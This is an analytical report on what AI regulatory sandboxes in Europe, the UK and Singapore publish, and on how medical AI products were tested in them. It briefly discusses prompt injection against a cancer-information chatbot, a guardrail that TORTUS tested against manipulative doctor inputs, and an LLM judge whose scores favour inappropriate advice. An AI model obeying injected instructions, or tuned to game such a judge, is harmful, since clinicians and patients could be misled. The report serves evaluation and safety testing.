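The 2026 amendment also allows the AI Office to open its own sandbox for the AI systems it supervises. Broadly, these are systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions, including for medical devices and other regulated products, so Tarnside would have to use a national sandbox.

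When the Commission proposed the amendment, it planned for the AI Office to run this sandbox from 2028, according to the law firm CMS. The final text gives no date and says that the AI Office "may" set one up. The AI Office would replace the national authority where relevant, so publishing an exit report would presumably require agreement from both the AI Office and the participating firm. The AI Office would write the reports, so it would not need the firm's permission to read them.

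On 4 December 2026, the Council announced that member states had agreed common principles for regulatory sandboxes in every field, not just AI. The principles include exchanging experience, guidance on collecting and analysing results, and protecting confidential information (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The Commission had proposed the text in September. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) reads it as an attempt to build a shared European culture of innovation. The text is a recommendation, so a court could not use it to punish a country that publishes nothing from its sandboxes.

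### Terms in Spain, the UK and Norway

Spain's scheme is older than the AI Act. The preamble to Royal Decree 817/2023, which set up the scheme, names practical guides based on the trial as one of the intended results. Readers can learn from such guides without seeing the exit reports behind them. Article 57 does not affect sandboxes that exist under other national laws, so its consent rule will apply to the Spanish scheme only once Spain uses the scheme to meet its duty to run a national AI sandbox.

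The UK has one of the strictest confidentiality rules. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 prohibits the FCA from disclosing confidential information about a firm's business without the consent of whoever supplied it and, if different, whoever it concerns. Breaking the rule is a criminal offence. Regulations allow some disclosures that help the FCA or other bodies carry out their public functions, but no rule requires the FCA to publish each firm's final report on its test.

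The prohibition does not cover a summary if nobody could use it to work out information about a particular firm. The FCA can therefore describe what a group of firms learned. This works best for common findings, because readers could identify the firm behind an unusual one even if the summary didn't name it.

Section 132 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence for ICO staff to disclose non-public information about an identifiable business without lawful authority. The ICO has that authority if the firm consents, but it can also have it without consent if disclosure is necessary for its work, or is in the public interest after weighing everyone's interests. The firm therefore has less control than under the AI Act, where its refusal is enough to block publication of the exit report. The ICO may publish when it has lawful authority, but it does not have to.

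No statute sets out who may see the results of the AI Airlock, an administrative programme of the MHRA, so the general law on official information applies. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask the MHRA for its records. The MHRA can refuse if disclosure would be likely to harm a firm's commercial interests and the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A separate exemption protects information that a firm supplied in confidence. Outsiders can at least make the MHRA justify its refusal, whereas the FCA can refuse most such requests outright because a statute bans disclosure.

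Norway's data protection authority sets its disclosure terms before a sandbox project starts. It gives firms free advice, and in return they accept openness about the authority's assessments. Firms know these terms before they see any results, and can decline to apply if they object. Officials must still keep business secrets confidential. The terms cover the authority's legal reasoning, and an advisory sandbox may have little else to publish.

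| Scheme | Who writes the exit report | Who can stop its publication | What must be public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (and Spain's scheme, once it serves as the national AI sandbox) | The authority | The firm or the authority | An annual report on the sandbox, or an abstract of it |
| FCA | The firm | The firm, with exceptions for public functions | No individual report |
| ICO | The ICO, which shows the firm a draft | The ICO; the firm can object but has no absolute veto in statute | No individual report, by statute |
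| AI Airlock | The MHRA | The MHRA; the firm can object that information is confidential | No individual report, by statute |
| Norwegian Data Protection Authority | The authority | Nobody, for the authority's assessments; business secrets stay protected | The authority's assessments, under the terms of entry |

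## Published exit reports: what they tell an outsider

The ICO has published nearly all of its exit reports, though no statute obliges it to. Its yearly lists showed 29 completed projects by June 2026, and 28 of them have a public report. Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, publishes the other long series. In March 2026, its *Reports from the sandbox projects* listed 17 project reports and one more that draws on experience from several projects.

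Eight of the ICO's 28 reports (29%) concern AI, counting face recognition and software that estimates a person's age. In Norway, about 12 of 17 (71%) do. Some projects are borderline, so another reader might count one or two more or fewer. For example, Kestrix uses thermal images to find heat loss in buildings. An older ICO page describes it as an AI project, but its entry in the current list does not mention AI.

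The one completed ICO project without a published report is a system that uses AI and sensors in bedrooms to predict falls. Its developers, Eclipse Digital Solutions and Geutebruck (UK), left the sandbox in November 2025, according to the ICO. The ICO has disclosed their application, which mentions a care home trial due to start in January 2024. Outsiders can therefore find out that the firms planned a trial, but not what they learned from it.

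Datatilsynet used to write Norway's exit reports, but participants wrote at least three of the four that it added in February 2026, after a joint sandbox with the financial regulator. *Datadeling for å bekjempe bedrageri* (DNB, Nordea, SpareBank 1, Eika Gruppen and Norsk Regnesentral, 2026) covers data sharing against fraud. *Sandkasserapport* (Eika Gruppen and KPMG, 2026) covers money laundering, and *Regulatoriske avklaringer for datadeling i BankID Antisvindel 2.0* (Stø, 2026) covers Norway's electronic ID. All three are about what the law lets firms share.

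A developer who wants to build a safer product would read any exit report to find out which harm the participant examined, whether anyone measured it, what went wrong, what is missing, and what others should do differently.

### What another developer could copy from Onfido

Onfido, a British company, checks identities for clients such as banks by comparing a customer's selfie with the photo on an identity document. Its software can accept an impostor or reject a genuine customer. If it makes these mistakes more often with people from some parts of the world, those people are easier to impersonate or have more trouble opening a bank account. Onfido joined the sandbox in July 2019 because it recognised that its technology "was likely not responding to all individuals equally".

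The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020) on Onfido's project sets out a sensible research plan. Onfido would label its images by group, measure how well the software worked for each group, try several ways of training it, measure again on a different set of images, and keep monitoring. The second set of images shows whether a remedy works on new cases, which Tarnside never checked.

The exit report on Onfido contains no error rate for any group, before or after the changes. Only three of the 24 numbered paragraphs in its main chapter deal with the results. Onfido told the ICO that the experiments appeared successful, and the ICO concluded that the firm had "reportedly" reduced the bias significantly. That wording suggests the ICO was passing on the firm's account without checking the figures.

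The ICO's report links to a separate research paper that contains the technical finding. In *Reducing Geographic Performance Differentials for Face Recognition*, Bruveris and Gietema (2020), two Onfido researchers, compared false acceptances and false rejections across countries. They took a face recognition model and trained it further on selfies and document photos, which is a standard way to adapt a model to a particular job. The extra training improved the model's overall performance but made the bias significantly worse, because some countries supplied far more images than others. The researchers then changed how the training process sampled images so that the best-represented groups no longer dominated, which reduced the bias.

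A routine improvement can raise a model's average performance while making it less fair, and other developers need this kind of safety knowledge. Readers of the ICO's report would learn this only by following the link.

The sandbox's contribution to the finding is hard to judge. Onfido joined to make sure its research was lawful, and its researchers published their paper seven months before the exit report came out. They might have done the same work without the sandbox.

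The sandbox's own contribution was mostly legal, and the report describes it in much more detail. Onfido labelled each image with the country that had issued the identity document. The ICO thought these labels probably revealed people's ethnic origin, which would make them "special category" data that a firm needs an extra legal justification to use. It identified one in British law, which allows organisations to use such data to check whether they treat groups equally, provided that they do not use it to make decisions about particular people, are unlikely to cause substantial damage or distress, respect objections, and write a short policy document.

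The ICO also advised that Onfido was legally a "processor" when it checked a customer's identity on a bank's behalf. But it became a "controller", with its own responsibility for using the data lawfully, when it used images from many clients to improve its own software.

Another British developer could adopt most of this advice, after checking whether the law had changed since 2020. The advice could also lead to safer products, because a firm that believes it is not allowed to record ethnicity cannot find out whether its software fails more often for one ethnic group. A French developer could copy the research plan and perhaps the reasoning about the two roles, but not the justification for using ethnic data, which comes from a British statute. The EU's data protection law has the same general exception, but it applies only where there is a suitable EU or national law.

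Neither developer could copy the result. Each would have to measure its own model's errors, find out which groups they affected, choose a sampling method and check whether it made the model worse for anyone else. Each would also have to decide whether country labels were good enough. If the software wrongly rejects 1% of the majority in a country and 5% of an ethnic minority that makes up a tenth of the population, the country's average is 1.4%, which hides the minority's higher error rate. Onfido told the ICO that it planned to use finer groups in future.

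### Reports that come before the results

West Yorkshire Police brought a tool into the sandbox whose errors could do more harm. When an officer records an incident of domestic abuse, the tool uses police records to predict whether the next 12 months will bring no further abuse, a less serious offence or a more serious one. A missed warning could leave a victim without help, and a false one could lead the police to intervene in someone's life without good reason. Police forces already use a checklist called DASH for this purpose, but several studies have found that it predicts poorly.

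The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2025) on this project describes the data in detail. The police supplied records of 786,632 incidents between 2010 and 2022. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence Based Policing trained the model on a quarter of a million of them, using more than 140 variables, and tested it on another quarter of a million. That test must have produced figures for the model's accuracy on past cases, but the report does not include them.

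The ICO's report contains no results from live use. The ICO had planned to receive regular updates from a shadow pilot, in which a tool normally runs in the background without affecting decisions. The police then changed the timing and switched to a trial deployment in Leeds, so the ICO advised on preparations instead. The sandbox work ended in July 2025. The trial had not begun when the ICO wrote its report, and the police planned to measure accuracy only after 12 months.

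The report contains useful advice on how to test such a tool. The police plan to count missed warnings and false alarms separately for each demographic group, and to compare these with the errors that officers make using DASH alone. This is a fairer test than expecting the tool to make no errors. The ICO also told the police to record each time an officer disagrees with the tool. Without that record, they could not tell whether fair results came from the tool itself or from officers correcting it, as the nurse did in Tarnside's trial.

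The ICO also gave advice on proxies, which are variables that stand in for a characteristic such as ethnicity. The police had removed postcodes because they could act as proxies. The ICO suggested looking for other variables that correlate strongly with a protected characteristic, giving 70% to 100% as an example. Developers can easily copy this check, but it would miss variables that reveal ethnicity only in combination. For example, four uncorrelated variables that each have a 40% correlation with ethnicity have a joint correlation of 80%.

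The ICO warns that other organisations may not be able to apply its views in the same way, and some of its advice would indeed be wrong elsewhere. The ICO thought it highly unlikely that the police should collect more data about minorities to make the model more accurate for them, because this would put those groups under more police surveillance. For Tarnside, however, collecting more messages from older patients might be the right remedy.

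The ICO was also frank about a mistake in the police's first assessment of the tool's risks. The police scored severity mainly by the effects on budgets, performance targets and the force's reputation, said little about the people involved, and had no scale for how likely each harm was. They revised the assessment after the ICO pointed this out.

Cancer Awareness Trust's project ended earlier still. The trust planned a free website where people could ask questions about cancer. A program would find relevant passages in a library of material checked by cancer specialists, and a commercial language model would use those passages to write an answer. The trust went into liquidation before the ICO published its report.

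The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2026) on the project names possible harms, including wrong answers, bias, users who mistake the answers for medical advice, and text that tricks the model into ignoring its instructions. It also lists remedies, such as trusted sources, disclaimers and filters. But it doesn't report how often the model gave a wrong answer, or whether any remedy reduced the number. The trust tested designs with users during the project, and the report mentions what those tests covered but not what users did or misunderstood.

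One warning about privacy would help other developers even without figures. The trust wanted to let people ask questions without opening an account, but this wouldn't make them anonymous, because they could type identifying details into the question box and the system would collect technical data such as IP addresses. Tarnside's patients could reveal themselves in the same way. The ICO also noted that people often ask on behalf of a parent or child, which makes it difficult to rely on consent.

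Because of the liquidation, the ICO left out a detailed account of what the trust had delivered and published only "generalisable insights". The report does not explain why the trust failed, and nothing in it suggests that safety was the reason. The ICO published less detail than usual, although it might have been able to publish more about the product's weaknesses, since a defunct organisation has no customers to lose.

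Norway's reports cover similar topics. Finterai, a start-up, wanted to help banks detect money laundering without sharing their customers' data. Each bank has too few criminal transactions to learn from, so its software raises too many false alarms. Finterai proposed federated learning, in which each bank trains a model on its own data and the banks combine what the models have learned rather than the data. An attacker might still be able to reconstruct personal data from a trained model. The summary in Datatilsynet's *Finterai* describes this risk as low but difficult to evaluate, and gives no test result, so a developer with a different model would not know whether the same rating applied. The summary's other two conclusions concern the legal roles of Finterai and the banks, and how much customer data each bank may collect.

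Datatilsynet's summaries of other projects also begin with legal questions. With Helse Bergen, a hospital trust, it explored what data protection law requires of a tool that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. The welfare agency NAV wanted to predict which people on sick leave would need follow-up two months later, so that others could skip unnecessary meetings. A project with Ahus, another hospital trust, came closer to safety because Datatilsynet and Norway's equality ombud examined whether an algorithm that predicts heart failure might work better for some patients than for others. None of these summaries gives an error rate.

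### A Danish comparison

Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, opened its AI sandbox with the country's digital agency in 2023. It chose two of 23 applicants for the first round. One was the insurer Tryg, which was developing a language-model assistant to summarise the documents in accident claims. A claim often comes with 20 to 50 pages of attachments, and sometimes more than 100. Claims handlers and doctors would use the summary when deciding how severe a customer's permanent injury is, so an omission could cost the customer money.

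Datatilsynet's *Dokumentassistent som støtteværktøj i forsikringssager* (2025) explains how Tryg chose its test cases. Tryg selected 200 of the 16,000 closed claims that met its criteria, and used 20 to develop the assistant and 180 to test its quality. The report gives no results, and Tryg may not have finished the tests.

The description of the sample is still useful because it shows how little the tests could prove. Tryg wanted the 200 claims to represent its whole caseload, but it also chose claims that would keep development simple, and at first only those that had led to a payment. Good results on these claims would not show how the assistant handles complicated or unsuccessful ones. The sample is also small, so even if the assistant made no serious mistakes in 180 independent cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as one in 60.

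The Danish officials suggested two checks for bias that other developers could use. Tryg could look at how the documents refer to injured people, and at whether hospitals word the same information differently. They also warned that removing too much personal data could make the summaries wrong or incomplete. A developer in another country would face the same conflict between privacy and accuracy.

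The report is less definite about the law than the ICO's. Datatilsynet took no position on which general legal basis was correct, or on whether Tryg could reuse old claims to test the assistant, although it thought several factors suggested that Tryg could. Another insurer would learn which questions to ask, but would have to answer most of them itself. The other report from the first round, Datatilsynet's *Talegenkendelse og taleklassifikation som støtteværktøj for personale inden for sundheds- og omsorgsområdet* (2026), is about speech recognition for health and care staff. It also has chapters on the legal basis and on who is responsible for the data.

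The Danish and British officials found nearly the same flaw in the risk assessments they reviewed. West Yorkshire Police had no scale for likelihood, and Tryg did not make clear why it rated an event as likely or unlikely. Such a rating is difficult to justify without knowing how often the product fails. The police plan to use results from their trial to revise their scores.

| Report | Harm examined | Results given | Problem disclosed | Missing |
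|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO on Onfido | Identity checks that fail more often for some groups | None, but a link to the firm's paper | Bias, without its size | Error rates by group |
| ICO on West Yorkshire Police | Missed or false warnings of abuse; discrimination | None | First risk assessment said little about harm to people | Accuracy on past cases |
| ICO on Cancer Awareness Trust | Wrong or biased answers; loss of anonymity | None | Liquidation, without reasons | Findings from user tests |
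| Norway's Datatilsynet on Finterai (summary) | Reconstruction of customers' data | None | None | Evidence for the "low" risk rating |
| Denmark's Datatilsynet on Tryg | Incomplete or biased summaries of claims | None | Unexplained risk ratings | Results from the test cases |

### Does the regulators' remit explain the gap?

All five documents offer lessons for others, mostly about how to interpret the law. Their safety knowledge is mainly about ways a product could cause harm and measures that might help. The West Yorkshire report has the most safety knowledge, because it also explains how to look for unfair errors. None of the five states how often a harm occurred or how much a remedy reduced it.

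These authorities enforce privacy law. The ICO's job was not to find out whether a chatbot gives good advice about cancer, and its staff are not oncologists. Bias and errors come up because data protection law requires organisations to treat people fairly and keep personal data accurate. Other laws and regulators cover much of the rest. In the West Yorkshire report, for instance, the ICO points out that the police have separate duties under equality law that the sandbox did not cover.

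This is a good explanation of why the reports contain little about medical or physical safety, but not of why they contain no measurements of privacy risks, which are within the remit. A tester could take records that a firm believes to be anonymous, try to identify the people in them, and count the successes. The ICO recommends in the Cancer Awareness Trust report that organisations assess their data from the viewpoint of a "motivated intruder", but the report contains no such test. Finterai or the banks could also have attacked a trial model trained on invented customers' data and published how much of that data they recovered.

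A better explanation is that these sandboxes are advisory and firms often enter them before they have a finished product. When Good With, a start-up developing a financial assistant for young adults, left in 2023, the ICO had seen only early, unfinished designs. In July 2026 the ICO acknowledged that existing sandboxes give limited support to tests on live data that push legal boundaries, as MLex (2026) reported. It thought a sandbox with temporary exemptions from data protection law was feasible, but said Parliament would have to pass a law first.

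Officials hedge most of their legal advice with "likely" or "may", and the advice can go out of date quickly. For example, the ICO notes that it assessed automated decisions by West Yorkshire Police under rules that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 was about to change.

Readers can rely more on a lesson that recurs in several projects, but someone has to compare the projects to find it. In July 2024 the ICO published a 29-page report on the experience of 14 participants, about half of it on data protection questions. Norway's Datatilsynet has used its projects to write a general report on how to be open with people about AI.

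### What the documents cannot show

A published report may have no readers. The trade publication Biometric Update covered the Onfido report, but its headline, *Onfido’s use of biometric data for bias research meets legal requirements*, included only the legal conclusion, not the finding that ordinary training had made the bias worse. West Yorkshire Police did more to share what it had learned, presenting it to the College of Policing, to the council of police chiefs and at international conferences. These presentations show that the lessons reached an audience, but not that any other force changed its tools.

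The reports also give an incomplete picture. The ICO consults participants before it publishes, and readers cannot see what changed as a result. The reports may also leave out regulatory learning from the workshops. Outsiders would learn more from the underlying documents, especially the impact assessments, in which organisations set out the risks to people and their plans for reducing them. The ICO reviewed such assessments from West Yorkshire Police and Cancer Awareness Trust but did not include them in its reports.

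When a report has no error rate, an outsider usually cannot tell whether nobody measured it, the test was unfinished, or someone left the figure out. If nobody measured it, the next developer has to design a test from scratch. Otherwise, the developer could wait for the unfinished test's results or ask for the missing figure.

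## Technical tests inside sandboxes: the UK trials of medical AI

Unlike the exit reports from data protection authorities, those from the MHRA's AI Airlock often give a product's failure rate. Airlock participants ran their products on thousands of documents, a few tried them in working hospitals or clinics, and the MHRA published many of the results. Another developer would find it hard to work out which of these results would hold for a different product.

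### Who runs the tests

The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) counts about 40 applications, 44% of them from firms with fewer than ten employees, like Tarnside. The MHRA admitted five candidates, and four completed the pilot after one became insolvent and withdrew. Applicants that wanted more than a workshop had to bring their own data and a place to test, which favoured firms that could already test their products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) counts 51 applications and seven candidates for the second phase, which ran until March 2026.

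The Airlock uses simulation workshops, virtual tests and real-world tests. At one workshop, the digital health company Numan presented four versions of Nu, its AI health coach for people on a weight-loss programme, to regulators and other experts. The simplest version gave general lifestyle advice, and the most advanced remembered past conversations and discussed blood tests. The group debated when telling a user that their iron is low becomes a diagnosis of iron deficiency. They agreed that a disclaimer was unlikely to settle the question, but did not find an exact boundary. The discussion is useful for interpreting the law, but nobody measured how often Nu gave bad advice.

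Virtual tests take place away from patients. In a real-world test, the product runs in a hospital or clinic alongside normal care, but staff do not use its outputs to make decisions about patients. This protects patients from an untested product, but the test cannot show whether patients do better or worse when staff use the product, or how carefully doctors check its outputs when a decision depends on them.

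The second phase was mostly discussion. Four of the seven candidates took part only in workshops. NHS England and Panakeia, a company that makes software for reading tissue slides, also ran virtual tests. Only TORTUS, which makes software that writes doctors' notes, tested its product on real consultations. Staff took notes at the pilot's workshops, which the MHRA did not record because it wanted people to speak freely. The MHRA calls the findings exploratory because nobody analysed the discussions using a structured method.

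The firms run the technical tests themselves. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) states on its cover that MHRA staff helped to frame the hypotheses and advised on methods in the second phase, but the firms carried out every virtual and real-world test, analysed the results and wrote the case studies. In the pilot, Airlock staff saw neither the test datasets nor the products' technical files, some of which did not exist yet. The MHRA considered this appropriate because it wanted to find weaknesses in regulation, not to approve products. Outsiders should therefore treat the figures as the firms' own results, published by a regulator that did not check the data behind them.

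### Language models that mark other language models

Radiologists usually end a report with an "impression", a short summary of what matters. Philips is developing AutoImpression, a tool that uses a language model to draft this summary. To test it properly, the company needs a wide range of reports, including some with unusual findings that a collection of real reports may lack. So Philips had a language model write 4,000 synthetic reports based on real ones from MIMIC-IV, a public database of American hospital records. It then examined whether the synthetic reports were good enough to use in tests.

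People could not read and grade that much text, so Philips used another language model as a judge. It scored each impression from 0 to 10 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and groundedness (whether the report's findings support the impression). Two radiologists then reviewed the judge's scores for 70 impressions, which produced 140 verdicts on each quality. They agreed with the judge in 84% of verdicts on clarity, 78% on groundedness and 75% on accuracy, but only 65% on completeness.

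Some of the disagreements had a pattern that other developers could look for. The judge gave higher scores to impressions that recommended a next step, even when the advice was inappropriate. For instance, it gave higher scores for recommending surgery, which the radiologists said went beyond what a radiologist would typically suggest. A company that adjusted its product to raise its scores from such a judge could make the product worse.

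Philips also tested the judge by planting errors in 20 real and 20 synthetic reports. It made five clinically important changes to each report, such as swapping left and right or naming the wrong organ. The published case study does not give how many of these errors the judge caught, the figure that would best show whether anyone should rely on the judge.

The MHRA acknowledges two further weaknesses in the Philips test. The language model Philips used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had MIMIC-IV in its training data, so it may have done better on these reports than it would on unfamiliar ones. Philips also ran out of time to assess AutoImpression's clinical accuracy. Others can therefore learn from the case how to test such a tool, but not how often this one would mislead a doctor.

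NHS England found a different problem with automatic judges. Its Safe Summarisation tool drafts a summary of a patient's hospital stay for a clinician to check. Its language model will need replacing from time to time, so NHS England wanted to know whether automatic scores would detect a change in quality. The scores did detect one when NHS England replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The summaries became more complete and concise, but less readable.

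The team then tested whether the scores would reveal a change in the patients. It used four weeks of synthetic notes and introduced a disease new to the models halfway through. The scores did not change in response. NHS England's case study gives two explanations with very different implications for safety. The tool may have made sense of the disease from the symptoms around it and summarised the notes correctly, leaving no errors to detect, or the judge may have missed errors because the disease was new to it too. Clinicians could have found out which was right by reading the summaries.

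Completeness scores fell only when the team deleted the symptoms and other context, leaving little more than the disease's name. NHS England acknowledges that this test was artificial, because the tool then had less information. It concluded that hospitals would do better to watch for unexpected terms in the notes and to act quickly on feedback from users.

Automatic judges proved unreliable in different ways in two unrelated products, and together the two cases give a stronger reason to warn other developers than either would alone. The percentages apply only to the judges tested, but other developers can use the same method to check their own. If Tarnside used a language model to check its triage rankings, it could plant dangerous mistakes, count how many the judge caught, and have doctors review a sample.

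### Zero errors in 436 answers

Language models sometimes make plausible statements that are false or unsupported, which developers call hallucinations. One remedy is to have the model base its answer on passages from a trusted library, a method called grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation. Cancer Awareness Trust planned to use this method for its website.

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline uses grounding to answer doctors' questions from official British clinical guidelines and a standard reference book on medicines. In the Airlock, AutoMedica compared the tool with ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose model. Doctors received random questions based on the same guidelines and reference book, and answered them using one of the two systems without knowing which. People then evaluated every answer. AutoMedica tested an early prototype and later an improved version.

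| Version tested | System | Answers evaluated | Hallucinations | Failures to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| Prototype | ChatGPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Improved version | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Improved version | ChatGPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of 23 to 0. But the 3/*n* rule limits what this result can show, as it did for Tarnside's live trial. With no hallucinations in 436 independent answers, SmartGuideline's true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, or one in 145. The rule comes from the probability of seeing no hallucinations when the true rate is *p*, which is (1 − *p*)^436 and falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.7%.

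AutoMedica planned its test to detect a difference between the two systems, and 203 answers from each would have been enough for that. But the company would need about 3,000 answers without a hallucination to show that the rate is below one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000. Adding the 413 answers from the first round would halve the upper limit on the hallucination rate, but AutoMedica changed the tool between rounds, so those answers came from a different product.

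The calculation also depends on the answers being independent. Suppose the 436 questions covered only 100 medical topics, and the tool got either all or none of the questions on each topic right. The test would then contain 100 independent cases, and the true rate could be as high as 3%.

Panakeia's case study contains a real example of this problem. Its software checks slides of bowel tumours for a genetic feature that affects treatment. The company describes a test on 791 patients and reports an accuracy of 94.36%, with a confidence interval of 93.29% to 95.30%. But those patients supplied 2,636 slides, and the software gave a definite answer for about 2,109 of them. The published percentages fit 1,990 correct answers out of 2,109, so Panakeia appears to have counted slides rather than patients. Answers for slides from the same tumour tend to be right or wrong together, so the interval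 is probably too narrow.

AutoMedica put 1,000 questions to SmartGuideline ten times each and found that the answers hardly varied in meaning. This consistency matters to doctors, but the tool could still be giving the same wrong answer each time.

Another developer would need to know what AutoMedica counted as a hallucination. Of ChatGPT-4o's 23, 12 contained correct information that the source material did not support, 8 cited the wrong guideline and 7 contained factual errors, with some answers in more than one group. If only factual errors are counted, ChatGPT-4o's rate falls from 5.3% to 1.6%. SmartGuideline still did better, with no factual errors, but the evidence is weaker because two equally reliable systems would produce a split of 7 to 0 by chance in about one comparison in 64.

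### Does one test justify recommending grounding?

After the pilot, the MHRA recommended that its guidance encourage grounding, and that developers retest the whole product after any such change in case other errors became more common. That warning was sensible, because the SmartGuideline prototype avoided hallucinations partly by refusing to answer. Even the improved version's answers depended on how a question was worded. It could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when a doctor asked for the "referral criteria".

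AutoMedica gave these failures the lowest severity score because a doctor cannot make a wrong decision based on a missing answer. That score may be too low, since a doctor in a hurry might guess or use a less reliable tool.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of grounding, because SmartGuideline differed from ChatGPT-4o in other ways, including strict safety rules and its own system for organising medical information. AutoMedica would have had to run the same model with and without grounding to measure its effect. The test also favoured a grounded tool because the questions came from the kinds of sources in its library. Doctors also ask about patients with several diseases at once, or about treatments that no guideline covers. The MHRA notes that AutoMedica had no time to find out whether its approach works with other models.

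OncoFlow, another company in the same pilot, makes software that helps teams of cancer specialists prepare for meetings by summarising patients' records and matching patients to treatment guidelines. It developed and tested the software on 9,000 pathology reports and 3,000 radiology reports from breast cancer patients at a London hospital trust. OncoFlow used grounding for the treatment matching, and its best version found the relevant guidelines with 92% accuracy. The company still reports a hallucination rate of 3.4%, which suggests that grounding does not always prevent hallucinations. This rate is not directly comparable with AutoMedica's zero, because the case study does not define a hallucination or give the number of answers behind the figure.

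OncoFlow also describes how grounding can fail. If a guideline is badly structured, the program may miss the key recommendation. If it finds nothing relevant, as can happen with a rare tumour, the model may make a confident suggestion without support. The remedy was to flag uncertain outputs for a person to review. Other developers can use this kind of safety knowledge to decide which cases to test, even though their error rates will differ.

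OncoFlow's project mainly aimed to find good ways of explaining an AI system's outputs. The company expected simple rule-based programs to be easier to explain and language models to perform better, but the rule-based program performed too badly to be a serious alternative. OncoFlow then used statistical tools to estimate which details, such as the size of a tumour, had most influenced each output, and asked 16 clinicians what they wanted from an explanation. Twelve said that understanding the AI's reasoning was extremely important, and all 16 preferred text combined with visuals. These answers can help other developers design a screen. But the published results do not include a test of whether explanations helped doctors notice a wrong recommendation, which is what matters most for safety.

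The two cases support a modest version of the MHRA's recommendation. Developers whose tools answer questions from an established body of guidance have good reason to try grounding, provided that they measure both hallucinations and failures to answer. The cases do not show how much grounding would help another product. The MHRA's executive summary refers to grounding's "demonstrated ability" to reduce hallucinations, but the evidence better fits the more cautious wording in the chapter of recommendations, which mentions only its "potential".

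### What changes in real use

Newton's Tree makes FAMOS, a dashboard that monitors other companies' AI tools once hospitals are using them. It tracks the quality of the images fed into a tool, changes in the tool's outputs, and how often staff agree with it. Agreement matters because doctors can get used to accepting whatever a tool suggests, a habit called automation bias. The nurse who checked Tarnside's rankings could have developed the same habit.

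The company tested the dashboard with chest X-ray software at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow. Eight people, four at each hospital, reviewed 180 reports in total. Agreement with the AI stayed fairly stable in Leeds but rose over time in Glasgow, a statistically significant difference.

The readers in Glasgow were all trainees, and some of their sessions took place at night or early in the morning. Leeds had three radiographers with more than ten years' experience and one trainee, who all worked office hours. Either inexperience or tiredness could explain the result, but the test cannot separate their effects because the two occurred together. Newton's Tree points out that a single reader might also have caused the trend. Rising agreement does not prove over-reliance, since the readers may have been learning when the software was right. A better test would measure how often people agree with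 the software when it is wrong.

The executive summary presents a firmer finding than the test produced. The case study describes an unfinished analysis and says the trend "may suggest" automation bias. The summary says the pilot "identified a pattern of over-reliance" and lists fatigue, time pressure, distraction and inexperience as contributing factors. The safest lesson for another hospital is to monitor agreement among its own staff rather than assume that night shifts or trainees are the cause.

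The test of TORTUS in the second phase shows more clearly how results can change outside the laboratory. Its software listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, but it sometimes adds statements that nobody made. One draft recorded that a patient had never been exposed to asbestos, although nothing in the transcript supported this. A doctor who believed that note might rule out a lung disease too early.

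TORTUS has two safeguards against such problems. The Shell compares the draft with the transcript and removes or corrects unsupported statements. The Context Guardrail checks anything the doctor types into a text box and blocks instructions that go beyond note-taking, such as a request for a diagnosis. The company tested every combination of the two on simulated and real consultations. It then used a language model to identify notes with at least one unsupported statement that could affect a clinical decision.

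| Safeguards in use | Affected notes, simulated consultations | Affected notes, real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell worked well in both settings. The Context Guardrail reduced the problem in the simulations but had no statistically significant effect in real consultations, where the guardrail alone lowered the average share of risky statements in a note only from 2.9% to 2.8%. TORTUS had added a problematic instruction to every simulated consultation, whereas real doctors rarely try to manipulate the software, and only 15% typed anything into the box.

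The guardrail may still be useful, since the real consultations contained few attacks, if any, and so could not show how well it stops one. The MHRA concluded from the case that manufacturers who rely on artificial tests may prepare for rare situations and miss the variety of ordinary use. One product is enough to show that this can happen. Another company could run the same safeguards in both settings, as TORTUS did, but it could not assume that its own software would produce risky statements in 39% of notes.

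TORTUS was surprisingly open, given the theory that firms hide unflattering safety findings. It reported that a fifth of real notes still contained a potentially risky statement with both safeguards in use, and acknowledged that this could make its software function as a device in a higher risk class than the one it is registered in. But the report also serves as advertising for the Shell, and TORTUS concludes that every maker of such software should consider a similar safeguard. Nobody outside the company can easily check the figures, because TORTUS did not keep the real consultations, in order to protect patients' privacy.

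### Singapore's outside testers

Singapore has tried to separate the people who build a product from those who test it. In February 2025, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, which it set up to promote AI testing, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, and published the lessons in May.

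This arrangement reduces one weakness of the Airlock, where companies measured their own products. An outside tester has less reason to choose easy questions or stop before the results become embarrassing. But the tester is not fully independent, because it may hope for more work from the organisation whose product it tests.

The pilot's four main lessons concern how to test, rather than how often any particular product fails. Testers should begin with the risks that matter in a product's particular setting. They should expect to create test data, because suitable data rarely exist. They should examine the steps inside a system as well as its final answers. They may use language models as judges, but only with careful design and human checks.

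The last lesson closely matches what Philips and NHS England found. Two separate programmes reached the same conclusion with different products and testers, so it is more likely to hold elsewhere. The advice to look inside the system would also have helped to interpret AutoMedica's result. If its testers had recorded whether the program found the right passage before writing each answer, other developers could have seen how much of the improvement came from grounding.

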